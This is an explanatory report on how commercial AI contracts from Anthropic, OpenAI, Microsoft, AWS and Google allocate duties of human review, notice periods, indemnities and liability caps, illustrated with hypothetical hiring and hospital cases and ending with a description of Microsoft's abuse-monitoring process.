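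The customer still chooses what the agent can access, even though, as Khater rightly says, it loses control over individual outputs. A company can let an agent read its bank statements without letting it make payments, or require approval for any purchase over $200. OpenAI's wording fits this approach fairly well, because "appropriate" oversight of a restaurant booking might mean glancing at the confirmation afterwards, while a large bank transfer would need approval beforehand.

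### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small software firm sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain. The chain advertises 12 warehouse jobs and receives 400 applications. The tool sends each application to Claude through Microsoft's Foundry and gives the chain's recruiter a ranked list.

The firm is the customer, with duties to both Anthropic and Microsoft. The chain is an end user. Ranking applicants is on Anthropic's high-risk list, and it plainly affects employment opportunities, so Microsoft's oversight rule applies as well. On the text of Anthropic's policy and the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code, the firm owes the following:

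| Duty | Owed to | Record that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a qualified person review the rankings | Anthropic; Microsoft, as human oversight | Log of who opened each application, for how long, and what they changed; evidence of the recruiter's experience |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Anthropic; Microsoft, which requires disclosure of AI-generated decisions | Dated copy of the notice and a list of recipients |
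| Test the tool continuously | Microsoft | Dated results, with new tests after each change of model |
| Secure access | Microsoft | Login settings and access logs |
| Detect fraudulent accounts | Microsoft | Alerts and closed accounts |
| Control inputs and outputs | Microsoft | Filter settings and blocked requests |
| Provide a channel for complaints | Microsoft | Messages and the firm's replies |
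| Add safeguards specific to hiring | Microsoft | Written risk assessment |
| Give legally required notices and obtain consents for personal data | Microsoft | Privacy notices and consent records |
| Supervise the tool if it sends rejections by itself | Anthropic and Microsoft | Log of messages and of who could stop them |

The firm is responsible to Anthropic for the review but cannot carry it out, because the recruiter works for the chain. It therefore needs a flow-down clause in which the chain promises to review the rankings and notify applicants. Without the clause, the firm would answer to Anthropic for any steps the recruiter skipped and have little contractual recourse against the chain. Applicants cannot enforce any of these contracts, though statutes protect them separately in some places.

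Software can help with the review, for instance by disabling the "reject" button until the recruiter has opened the application, but it cannot make her read it. Reviewing 400 applications at two minutes each takes over 13 hours. If the log shows that she approved the entire list in 25 minutes, she spent less than four seconds on each applicant on average, and the log is evidence of a breach.

She might instead read the top 30 applications carefully and reject the other 370 unread. Many people would probably use such a tool this way, but on a plain reading it breaks Anthropic's rule, because rejecting a candidate is a covered decision and nobody reviewed the recommendations behind those 370 rejections. If she must study all 400, though, the tool saves her much less time, so the firm would be wise to ask Anthropic whether a brief check of each low-ranked application is enough.

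The firm could also redesign the tool so that Claude summarises each application and the recruiter ranks the applicants. Anthropic exempts summaries that are not the final recommendation. Alternatively, the tool could apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a forklift licence. Either design might free the firm from Anthropic's review and disclosure duties, though a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job influences the result almost as much as a low rank. Microsoft's duties would still apply, because they do not depend on whether the model makes a recommendation.

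Testing can reveal problems that a recruiter would miss. The firm could submit the same application under different names and check whether the rank changes. If it does, the firm may also be violating Microsoft's ban on predictive profiling that leads to discriminatory treatment.

Most of the records in the table are optional. Anthropic's policy does not require the firm to keep a log of reviews or send one to anyone, and Microsoft's code requires documentation mainly for autonomous systems. Even a full record of the prompts, which Anthropic does not normally get from a host, would not show what the recruiter did with the list. A breach would probably be discovered only through a complaint, a leak or a lawsuit. The firm still has good reason to keep the log. Kevin Williams, who runs the consultancy Ascend AI Labs, told Barry that the companies that survive the first major court verdict will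 be those with audit trails proving that a real person reviewed the output.

### Responsibility for outputs that users cannot control

These duties make customers responsible for the outputs of another company's model. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader version of this arrangement in consumer terms. It examines the terms for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, as archived on November 6, 2025, from the position of a consumer in the EU.

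The researchers wrote 59 questions, such as who is liable for outputs and what happens after a violation. Two people answered them separately for each service, reading 21 documents in total. They differed on 86 of at most 354 answers, and an adjudicator with experience of legal terms settled the differences with each pair. Some were probably oversights, but the number suggests that the terms are hard to follow even for people who read them closely to answer specific questions.

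All six services made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for outputs. They could suspend or terminate a user's access for violations, but none specified which violations would lead to which penalty or gave users guidance on how to keep outputs within the rules.

Pandit and colleagues accept that responsibility for inputs can be seen as fair, because users choose what to type, but they object that users cannot know what an automated filter will treat as a violation. They object more strongly to making users responsible for outputs, because an output depends on the model and the provider's hidden instructions as well as the user's request. A user who gets a forbidden result can only rephrase the request and try again.

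Providers can reply that only the customer knows how the model is being used. When Claude receives a job application, Anthropic cannot tell from the text whether the candidate is real or was invented for a trainee recruiter to practise on. The customer knows, and it also employs the recruiter and writes to the applicants. If Anthropic had to arrange human review itself, it would need to put staff inside every company that uses Claude in hiring.

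This is a good argument for making customers responsible for review and disclosure, but a much weaker one for making them responsible for defects in the model, which the provider trained and the customer cannot inspect. The study also excluded enterprise services, and a business usually has more control than a consumer. The hiring firm writes its own instructions to Claude, can test the tool before launch and can switch to another model. But if it finds in testing that Claude ranks some names lower, it can only work around the problem, because it cannot retrain Claude.

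A customer is in an even weaker position if the provider knows about a defect that the customer's tests miss. Khater recommends that businesses negotiate terms requiring providers to disclose known problems, and new ones as they emerge. According to Barry, large financial institutions have enough purchasing power to demand this, but most are not using it. A small firm that clicks to accept the standard terms does not have that power.

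## Notice periods for changed terms, retired models and security incidents

The firm with the hiring tool can test Claude before launch, but its results apply only to the version it tested and the rules in force at the time. The notice clauses in its contracts determine how long it has to react to a change. These clauses cover changes to the terms, the loss or weakening of a model, the suspension of the customer's access, and security incidents, which either side may have to report to the other.

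The table below draws on Anthropic's Commercial Terms and the May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates the Anthropic terms to June 17, 2025. The Microsoft entry comes from Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, which lists the precautions customers must take to keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims.

| Event | Company | Clause | Notice |
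|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terms | Anthropic | M.3 | 30 days; none if the law has changed |
| Changed terms | OpenAI | 16.13 | 30 days if OpenAI judges the effect material; otherwise none |
| Changed prices | Anthropic | H.1 | 30 days after posting, possibly less |
| Changed prices | OpenAI | 6.6 | 14 days |
| New copyright mitigations | Microsoft | Introductory note | Six months; possibly none for new models or features |
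| Reduced functionality | OpenAI | 2.3 | No minimum; the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave |
| Suspension | Anthropic | I.3 | "Reasonable efforts" to notify, with no deadline |
| Suspension | OpenAI | 8.2 | "Reasonable efforts" to notify beforehand, unless OpenAI must act sooner |
| Termination without a breach | Anthropic | I.2 | 30 days; immediate if the law prohibits the service |
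| Compromised account | Customer, to Anthropic | D.5 | "Promptly" |
| Unauthorised access | Customer, to OpenAI | 3.1 | "Promptly" |

### Changed terms

Anthropic emails customers when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy, although the contract also allows it to communicate by posting on its website. It has usually given about a month's notice of a new usage policy. The 2026 version took effect 35 days after publication. The 2025 version took effect on September 15, a month after the announcement, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its November 2026 changes.

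A month is plenty of time to add a sentence about AI to a website, but it is tight for the vendor that ranks prospective tenants, which may need to find qualified reviewers and amend its contract with every landlord. If the vendor has promised landlords 60 days' notice of new terms, it cannot pass on Anthropic's rules in time.

Anthropic does not always wait a month before a policy change takes effect. On December 8, 2026, it banned the use of Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep it secure. The ban took effect that day, according to *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, and Anthropic also added filters to three of its models.

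Anthropic's commercial terms treat the usage policy as part of the contract and allow immediate changes only in response to a change in law. Anthropic based this ban on its models' growing mathematical ability, not a change in law, so a business customer could argue that the ban does not bind it until January 7, 2027. Winning would achieve little, because the filters already block the banned work. Anthropic expects the filters to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but accepts that they may also stop legitimate research in number theory and complexity theory.

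There is a good safety reason to act quickly in a case like this, because with a month's warning, anyone trying to break a bank's encryption would know how long they had left. Customers can also obey a new ban immediately by stopping the work. New duties to act need longer notice than most new prohibitions because customers need time to prepare, for example to hire and train reviewers.

Notice periods vary among other providers. ConductAtlas quotes Google as promising "reasonable advance notice" of material changes, except in cases such as changes made for legal reasons. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, puts changes into effect 10 days after posting them. ConductAtlas compares these clauses with Anthropic's consumer terms, so business customers may have different terms.

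### What say customers have

A unilateral amendment clause lets one party change a contract without the other's agreement. Anthropic can amend its terms by posting a new version, but both parties must sign any amendment that a customer wants. OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" whether an update affects a customer materially enough to require 30 days' notice. Customers accept an update by continuing to use OpenAI's services after it takes effect.

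Customers who object to a change can leave, though this is easier with Anthropic, whose customers may terminate at any time. OpenAI says customers who disagree with an update may stop using the services or terminate under section 11 of the agreement. But section 11 allows termination only if the other party becomes insolvent, closes down, or commits a material breach and fails to correct it, so an update that the contract permits is not grounds for termination. A customer that stops using the services must still pay any minimum amount it agreed to spend.

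A signed order form offers better protection. OpenAI's updates do not apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice, except for changes required by law. The May 2025 agreement also ties each customer to the policies in force when it last signed an order form or renewed. On that wording, a customer that signed a 12-month order form in March 2026 would not be subject to OpenAI's new rule on police use until March 2027, unless it started using a newly added service. This makes planning easier for the customer, but a new safety rule may apply to some of OpenAI's largest customers last.

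Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, a customer may object when OpenAI brings in a new sub-processor, another company that processes the customer's personal data on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI must then try to address the concern. If they cannot agree within 30 days, either may end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the remaining period. The Services Agreement has no such procedure for objecting to a new usage rule.

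Customers can also complain, sometimes successfully. Anthropic says it revises its usage policy each year partly in response to customer feedback, and complaints helped persuade it to relax its election rules in 2025. But it has no contractual duty to consult anyone before making a change.

Keeping up with changes to the terms takes effort. The forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement* records a new main agreement introduced on May 31, 2025, and OpenAI introduced another on January 1, 2026. It revises its service terms separately. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* logs new sections in June and September 2026, and OpenAI updated the terms again in November.

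### Retired models

When a provider retires a model, customers have to switch to another. The replacement may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old model did not. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge summaries, which doctors check before signing. If a patient's file does not mention allergies, the old model writes "allergies not recorded". The new one writes "no known allergies", which reads well and could lead another doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. The hospital will not know about this error unless it tests the new model on files with missing information.

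Anthropic and OpenAI make customers responsible for evaluating outputs, so the hospital has to do this testing itself. The notice period determines whether it can finish before the old model is retired. The clauses on termination, suspension and amendment in Anthropic's commercial terms set no minimum notice for retiring a single model. The 30 days in the table apply when Anthropic ends the whole contract. For models used through a cloud host, the host's retirement dates apply instead.

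OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", but does not promise to email them before the update. Customers then have five business days to decide whether to terminate, and must give 30 days' notice if they do. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the same five-day limit in the 2026 agreement.

Suppose the hospital uses an OpenAI model and learns on March 1, 2027, that it will retire on April 30. The retirement date and the testing times here are invented, but the contractual deadlines follow OpenAI's clause:

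| Date | Under the contract | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | OpenAI emails the hospital | Staff start adapting their instructions to the new model |
| March 8 | Last day to give notice of termination | Testing has not begun |
| March 15 | | Doctors start checking the new model's drafts for 500 past patients |
| April 5 | | Staff fix problems and repeat the failed cases |
| April 7 | Contract ends if the hospital gave notice on March 8 | |
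| April 19 | | A four-week trial begins on one ward |
| April 30 | The old model retires | The trial is still running |
| May 17 | | The trial ends and the safety committee starts its review |
| May 24 | | The committee approves the new model |

The hospital has to decide whether to leave one week before testing begins, so it cannot base the decision on how well the new model works. If it gives notice on March 8, it loses the old model 23 days earlier than if it stays. If it stays, 24 days pass between the old model's retirement and the committee's approval. Doctors could write the summaries themselves during that time, but a busy hospital may be tempted to start using the new model everywhere before the trial is over.

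It is also unclear whether the hospital would have this right to terminate. OpenAI could argue that retiring the old model does not reduce functionality because the replacement does everything it did. Leaving could also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately when an agreement ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause", which OpenAI does not define. If the hospital had promised to spend $600,000 and had paid $200,000, it could owe the other $400,000. OpenAI expressly promises a refund to customers who leave over a new sub-processor, but the clause on reduced functionality contains no such promise.

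Microsoft gives customers six months to adopt new copyright mitigations, which would be long enough for the hospital's entire test programme. However, requirements for a new model can apply from the day it launches, so a customer that has to replace a retired model may need new precautions in place as soon as it starts using the replacement to keep Microsoft's protection against copyright claims. If a claim arises, Microsoft will ask the customer to prove that it took those precautions.

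The hospital's best protection is to negotiate a minimum notice period for model retirements in its order form, which takes precedence over OpenAI's main agreement. It could also keep its 500 test cases ready and run a second model on them each year, so that it has already tested an alternative when a retirement email arrives.

### Suspension and the June 2026 withdrawal

Customers have the least protection when a provider suspends access. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing, but not necessarily before the suspension. It may suspend access over a suspected violation or for reasons unrelated to the customer's behaviour, such as a legal prohibition, a material increase in the cost of providing the service, or the loss of a supplier it depends on. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

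On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare.

The notice periods in Anthropic's contract were of little use to customers here, because none applies when the law prohibits the service. The terms also exclude claims for lost profits and for the cost of buying a substitute. The models were unavailable for 19 days, so a customer that needed the hospital's 12 weeks to approve a replacement would have got the old model back long before completing that approval.

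OpenAI's customers would have been in a similar position. OpenAI may suspend access when the law requires it, and its agreement excuses failures caused by "governmental action".

A contract could not have entitled customers to a service that the government had prohibited, but it can determine who bears the cost of the interruption. A large customer could ask the provider to tell it about a government order the same day, suspend minimum payments while a model is unavailable, and keep an older model running as a backup where the law allows.

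### Security incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI both require customers to promptly report any break-in they discover on their accounts. Neither company defines "promptly", so a customer may think it responsible to investigate for a week before reporting the break-in, which would give the intruder another week of access.

The main agreements contain less about what providers must report to customers. In the 2024 contract for Claude on Vertex, Anthropic and the customer each promised to notify the other promptly of a known or suspected breach of confidential information. The confidentiality section of Anthropic's current commercial terms has no such promise. A separate addendum covers personal data, so the omission matters most for other confidential information, such as source code or merger plans.

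OpenAI gives customers a right to leave if it materially weakens its security measures, but they must use it within five business days "of the update". The period starts when OpenAI makes the change, and the clause does not require OpenAI to notify customers. A customer that checks the security page once a month could easily learn of the change after the deadline.

These clauses concern accounts and data, not dangerous behaviour by the model. If OpenAI discovered that a new model tends to invent statements about allergies, its main agreement would not expressly require it to warn the hospital. The agreement also does not expressly require the hospital to tell OpenAI if the hospital finds the problem. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, but sets no deadline and does not promise to pass the reports on to other customers.

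## Indemnities and liability caps

Suppose the hospital's new model wrongly writes "no known allergies", the doctor checking the summary misses the error, and the patient has a severe reaction to a drug. The hospital would probably have to pay the whole claim. The standard terms of model providers and cloud hosts cover customers mainly against intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims. They don't cover injury claims, and some require the customer to cover the provider's losses too.

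### What the provider covers

AI models sometimes reproduce parts of the works in their training data. A retailer that publishes a model's description of a lamp may not know that one paragraph comes from a magazine, but the magazine can still sue. An output indemnity covers the retailer against such a claim.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, AWS and Microsoft all offer customers some form of indemnity. Google Cloud describes two, one for claims about its training data and one for claims about outputs, while Anthropic covers both in a single clause. Microsoft had already promised to defend customers if its products infringed someone's rights, in a clause reproduced by Law Insider, a site that collects contract clauses. Its Customer Copyright Commitment extends that promise to what its AI products generate. *For Online Services*, the section of Microsoft's licensing terms that contains the commitment,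 also ends customers' obligation to defend Microsoft against claims over those outputs.

The provider controls the defence. AWS will pay only if the customer reports the claim promptly, cooperates and lets AWS run the case. Anthropic pays only for settlements it has approved, so a customer that settles with the magazine on its own may have to bear the cost.

Indemnity cover also depends on which model the customer chose. AWS lists the services it covers, which include its own Nova and Titan models, but it treats other companies' models on its Bedrock platform as "Third-Party Content". AWS added three services to the list on August 20, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). On Microsoft's Foundry platform, Claude and many open models are "Non-Microsoft Products", according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, and Microsoft accepts no liability for such products.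 The firm whose job-applicant tool uses Claude through Foundry would therefore have to seek any indemnity from Anthropic if someone sued over an output.

Companies further down the chain may have no cover for infringing outputs. IPsoft, for example, excludes these claims from the indemnity it gives its customers. A vendor like this might have an indemnity from its model provider for such claims, while the business that publishes the text has none.

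### When the cover lapses

OpenAI lists six situations in which its output indemnity does not apply:

- The customer or its end users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- They "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features.
- Someone modified the output or combined it with products or services from outside OpenAI.
- They had no right to use the input or the fine-tuning files.
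- The claim concerns a trademark.
- The infringing material came from a third party's offering.

OpenAI also excludes beta services and its Prompt-to-Voice feature altogether.

The exclusion for modified output could affect many ordinary customers. If the retailer's editor shortens the lamp description before publishing it, she has modified the output, and OpenAI could argue that the indemnity no longer applies, even though she left the copied paragraph untouched. Anthropic's similar exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification, so the same edit should not affect its indemnity. OpenAI's wording fits poorly with its instruction to evaluate outputs before using them, since people who check a text usually change it.

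Microsoft sets the most detailed conditions. Customers may not disable or evade the safety systems in any product the commitment covers. Where they can configure those systems, they must also take the precautions on a separate list. The April 2026 version of that list set two requirements for every such product except GitHub's.

One is a metaprompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's request, telling it not to infringe copyright. Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* offers sample wording for handling requests for books, lyrics, recipes and news articles. The other is a report on tests of whether the product reproduces other people's content. A company with a homework app might test it by requesting 300 song lyrics and book chapters and recording how often the app copies them. The company must address any significant, continuing reproduction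 that the tests reveal, keep the report, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

Customers using the Azure OpenAI service to generate text must also switch on two filters. One blocks known protected text, and the other blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. For code, customers may have the first filter label matches instead of blocking them, but they must then comply with any licence the label cites. Customers may also run the text filter asynchronously, but Microsoft does not cover text that the filter flags after delivery.

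A customer that asks Microsoft to take over a claim has to prove that it met every requirement. The claim may arrive years after the model produced the text, so a screenshot of current settings would not be enough. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) advises that a customer may need the version of the list of requirements that applied at the time. SAMexpert also points out that the list applies even to customers who keep every default setting. Such a customer could lose its cover simply because it never wrote a test report.

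| Company | Safeguards the customer must use | Evidence the customer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relevant citation, filtering and safety features | None specified |
| Microsoft | Copyright instruction, tests and, for some uses, specified filters | Test report and proof that it met every requirement |
| AWS | Available filters and tools; published instructions | Records sufficient to assess whether the cover applies |
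| Google Cloud | Responsible AI practices | None specified in its summary |
| Anthropic | No separate filter condition, but no cover for claims arising from a breach of the contract | None specified |

Providers can also withdraw indemnities. AWS told customers on February 2, 2026 that it would no longer protect them against patent claims over audio and video formats in six media services, according to The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs pushes liability to customers*. AWS objected to the fees some patent holders wanted. The change did not affect its indemnity for AI outputs, but it shows that a provider may drop an indemnity that becomes expensive. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, by contrast, bars OpenAI from materially reducing its output indemnity without the customer's written consent.

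### Why conditional cover encourages safeguards

A filter inconveniences the customer and mainly benefits other people. Suppose the homework app's filter blocks a copyrighted poem that a teacher has permission to use. Teachers complain, and an engineer wants to switch the filter off. The publishers it protects are not customers and may never learn of the decision. A conditional indemnity gives the company its own reason to leave the filter on, because the company would have to pay for any copyright claim itself if it switched the filter off.

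The arrangement also helps Microsoft detect breaches without inspecting customers, because those who want the cover must keep evidence that they met the conditions. By contrast, no provider rewards the firm handling job applications for proving that a recruiter read them.

The incentive is stronger the more likely the customer thinks a claim is. If the company puts the chance of a $900,000 copyright claim at one in 500 each year, the cover is worth about $1,800 a year to it, plus the legal fees it might save. It might well give that up to stop the complaints. A business that publishes thousands of AI-written articles a week has much more to lose. The firm that ranks job applicants would lose almost nothing, because its lists are unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright.

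The required safeguards have some benefits beyond copyright. A jailbreak filter that stops someone from extracting a novel may also stop them from using the same trick to get instructions for a weapon. But a customer could meet all of Microsoft's copyright conditions with a tool that discriminates against older applicants.

### Why injuries and discrimination are different

Providers probably limit their indemnities to intellectual property claims partly because software companies have long offered this kind of cover and buyers have come to expect it. Microsoft said it extended its commitment to the Azure OpenAI service partly to address customers' concerns about infringement claims. Another likely reason is that providers have considerable control over how often their models copy protected work, since they choose the training data and build the filters.

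The provider has less control over discrimination, which depends partly on the employer's criteria and on what the recruiter does with a ranking. Injury depends even more on how the output is used, because the same sentence about a drug might be harmless in a novel and fatal in a discharge summary. A provider that covered these claims would be insuring customers' decisions that it cannot see.

This explains why providers don't offer unlimited cover for such claims, but they could still agree, for example, to pay part of a discrimination claim if the employer had tested the tool with different names and kept a log of human reviews. Mark Khater, the Cambridge researcher who criticised providers' disclaimers for agents, similarly told Barry that businesses should ask for partial indemnities against losses from material inaccuracies in high-stakes outputs.

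Customers have slightly better protection against security failures. If OpenAI fails to follow its security measures, the customer may claim indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement normally excludes. But the liability cap still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, so a customer that loses millions after a break-in might recover only a year's fees.

### What the customer must cover

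Customers also give indemnities, which extend well beyond copyright. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover claims against OpenAI related to their applications, their inputs and outputs, or any use that violates the agreement. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over a customer's hiring tool, the customer would have to pay OpenAI's share of any award, even if the customer had followed every rule. OpenAI removed the word "defend" from its customer indemnity on May 26, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). A customer on the newer terms may therefore owe OpenAI the cost of a claim without having to run the defence.

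Anthropic requires less of its customers. They must cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks its usage policy, service-specific terms or other use restrictions, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. An employer that skipped the human review Anthropic requires for hiring would have broken the usage policy, so it could have to pay if the applicant sued Anthropic. The indemnity therefore creates a financial penalty for skipping the review only if someone sues Anthropic as well as the employer.

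The AWS Customer Agreement is broader than either. Customers must cover claims concerning any use of the services by them or their end users, whether or not anyone broke a rule. They must also pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas connected with those claims. Google's terms are closer to Anthropic's. A version for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, requires customers to cover claims arising from their own materials or from use that breaches Google's policies.

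Microsoft defines "High-Risk Use" as any use where a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. Customers must cover claims against Microsoft from such use, with no limit on liability, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. If the hospital had built its discharge tool on a Microsoft service and the patient sued Microsoft, the hospital might have to pay the damages Microsoft owed as well as its own.

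### Disclaimers and caps

To recover anything for an ordinary failure, a customer must show that the provider broke a promise, and providers promise very little about outputs. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation and otherwise provides them "as is". Anthropic provides its services and outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate or complete. If Claude misreads an applicant's degree, the error alone is not a breach of contract.

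Paying a provider for expert help does not necessarily get the customer a stronger warranty. SAMexpert reports that since August 2026, Microsoft's standard consulting terms have offered no warranty on the code, agents or prompts its consultants deliver, even when the customer pays for them. Microsoft still warrants that its consultants will work with professional care.

If the customer can prove a breach, two further limits apply. The terms generally exclude indirect losses, such as the profits a shop loses while its assistant is down. OpenAI's business terms still had this exclusion on August 19, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The terms also cap damages for the remaining losses. OpenAI and Anthropic base the cap on all of the past year's fees, while AWS includes only the fees for the services that caused the liability. For subscriptions, Microsoft bases it on what the customer paid for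 the product concerned, according to a clause collected by Law Insider.

Because these caps depend on past payments, they are lowest for new customers. A company that pays $10,000 a month has a cap of about $20,000 after two months, when it is still learning how the model fails, and a cap of $120,000 after a year.

The indemnities sit outside the caps:

| Company | Provider's uncapped indemnity | Customer's uncapped indemnity |
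|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Infringement by its services or outputs | Customer's applications, inputs and outputs; use that violates the agreement |
| Anthropic | Infringement through paid use or the resulting outputs | Inputs; use that violates its policies or restrictions |
| AWS | Infringement by its services or by outputs of listed AI services | Any use by the customer or its end users; breach of the agreement; disputes with end users |

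The caps formally protect both sides, because they also limit what a customer can owe for an ordinary breach. But the provider's uncapped indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, while the customer's may cover almost any claim arising from its product. OpenAI's terms also lift the cap on both sides' liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms don't list that exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law allows.

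### A $900,000 claim

Suppose a company pays OpenAI $120,000 a year for API access. It uses the models to write website articles and to rank job applicants, with a recruiter making the final decision. It has been a customer for over a year, so its liability cap is $120,000. The contract is OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, with the output indemnity in the November 2026 service terms.

In the first case, a publisher sues the company for $900,000 because an article copied one of its guides. The company had OpenAI's filters on, published the article unedited and had no reason to suspect copying. OpenAI pays the full $900,000 and the defence costs, which together are more than seven times what the company pays OpenAI in a year.

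If the company had switched off the relevant filters, the indemnity would lapse and the company would have to pay the $900,000 itself. It could not claim $120,000 under the cap, because a cap only limits an existing debt. OpenAI has made no other promise that its outputs will not infringe, and under the agreement the indemnities are the only contractual remedy for infringement.

Finally, suppose an applicant proves that the tool ranked her lower because of her age, and a court awards her $900,000. The output indemnity does not cover discrimination, so the company pays, whether or not the filters were on. The company might recover up to $120,000 if it could show that OpenAI broke the agreement, for instance because a documented setting for hiding applicants' ages did not work. That would still leave it at least $780,000 short, and OpenAI would probably argue that it owed nothing because the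 award was an indirect loss.

If the applicant also won $200,000 from OpenAI, the company would have to cover that as well, because the claim relates to its application.

| Claim | OpenAI bears | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, filters on | $900,000 | $0 |
| Copyright, filters off | $0 | $900,000 |
| Rejected applicant, no breach by OpenAI | $0 | $900,000 |
| Rejected applicant, breach by OpenAI | At most $120,000 | At least $780,000 |
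| Rejected applicant also wins $200,000 from OpenAI, no breach | $0 | $1,100,000 |

The second case might end differently with Anthropic, because its exclusions do not mention filters. Switching one off would end the indemnity only if doing so breached the contract and led to the claim.

### Who should bear the loss

Critics object that these terms place losses on people who can do little to prevent them. The legal scholars John Newman and Andres Sawicki reviewed 100 sets of terms for generative AI products and found that in 69.8% of them, users promised to pay if their use led to copyright claims against the provider, according to Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*. Newman and Sawicki call these users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. They argue that even careful users may be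 unable to avoid infringement, because the models are unpredictable, and that AI companies should be legally responsible instead.

The large providers' business terms look better than this on copyright, since the provider indemnifies a business that meets the conditions. Equitable Growth focuses mainly on consumers, who have less bargaining power and often use free products. Google's output indemnity, as quoted in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, applies only to services the customer has paid for, and Anthropic also covers only paid use.

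Businesses have little more protection than consumers against inaccurate outputs. According to Barry, every major enterprise provider disclaims warranties on the accuracy of outputs and typically caps damages at a year's fees. Khater told him that providers have allocated liability in a way "that suits them". Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, considers this the same structure that businesses have accepted from software vendors for decades.

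Providers can reply that customers pay less because they accept more of the risk. Anthropic states this in its contract, which calls the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain". Suppose each customer pays $120,000 a year, and each year one in 100 loses $900,000 to a claim that the provider does not cover. Covering these claims would cost the provider an average of $9,000 per customer, so it might raise the price to $129,000. A company that uses the model only to tidy spreadsheets would then help pay for the risks of companies that use it to reject job applicants. Customers with full cover would also have less reason to check what the model produces.

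This is a reasonable defence of a contract that a bank's lawyers have negotiated. It is less convincing for a small firm that clicks to accept the standard terms, because nobody offers the firm a choice between paying $120,000 without cover and $129,000 with it. Laws on unfair terms may limit some of these clauses, but the firm would have to rely on those laws after the loss.

The rejected applicant was not a party to the contract. The cap does not limit what she can claim from the employer, but it can reduce what she receives. If the employer has only $200,000 and no insurance, she may collect $200,000 of her $900,000, while the contract prevents the employer from recovering much of the rest from the provider.

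It is better to divide these losses according to who could have prevented them than by the size of the customer's bill. The employer should pay when nobody reads the applications, and the provider should pay when its model marks down older applicants. A cap of one year's fees treats both failures alike. Khater expects the most serious disputes to depend on what providers knew about their systems' limitations and when.

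Insurance could spread some of these losses, and insurers can set conditions for coverage. Khater predicts that insurers will change the terms sooner than regulators do, because underwriters will want evidence that the provider shares the risk before they cover a company's AI losses. If a provider refused to share the risk, its customers could not get adequate insurance. Insurers could also ask employers for review logs and test results, which would give the job-applicant firm a financial reason to keep records that its contracts mostly leave optional.

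## Monitoring, suspension and appeal

A provider can act only on breaches it knows about. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways the company learns of them, through its own detection systems and through reports from users. Detection systems probably matter more for products that customers build on an API, because the people who see the output often don't know which company's model produced it.

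### Microsoft's abuse monitoring

Microsoft analyses the prompts sent to models on its platform, and the models' replies, for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its code of conduct or product terms. For example, if a small company used an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud to run a writing app for crime novelists, this monitoring would cover the novelists' prompts and the model's replies.

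Microsoft explains that classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) first check prompts and replies for harmful text and images, and rate the severity of any they find. A stabbing scene might score as severe violence. A second system then looks for patterns in the customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Hundreds of such scenes would raise the app's score, and so would a user who kept trying to jailbreak the model.

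Looking for patterns helps because violations are rare. Anthropic found one violation of its election rules per 50,000 conversations. At that rate, a million conversations contain 20 violations. A classifier that caught all 20 but also flagged one in 1,000 innocent conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. Most innocent customers won't be flagged repeatedly for the same thing, but the crime app will, because its ordinary business looks like abuse.

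In the third step, another AI model reviews the flagged material by default, and Microsoft does not store the material it processes this way. If the model's confidence is too low, or the automated review is unavailable, an authorised employee may read the material on a secured workstation after a manager approves the request. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the employee must be located there. A human reviewer would quickly see that the stabbings are part of a novel.

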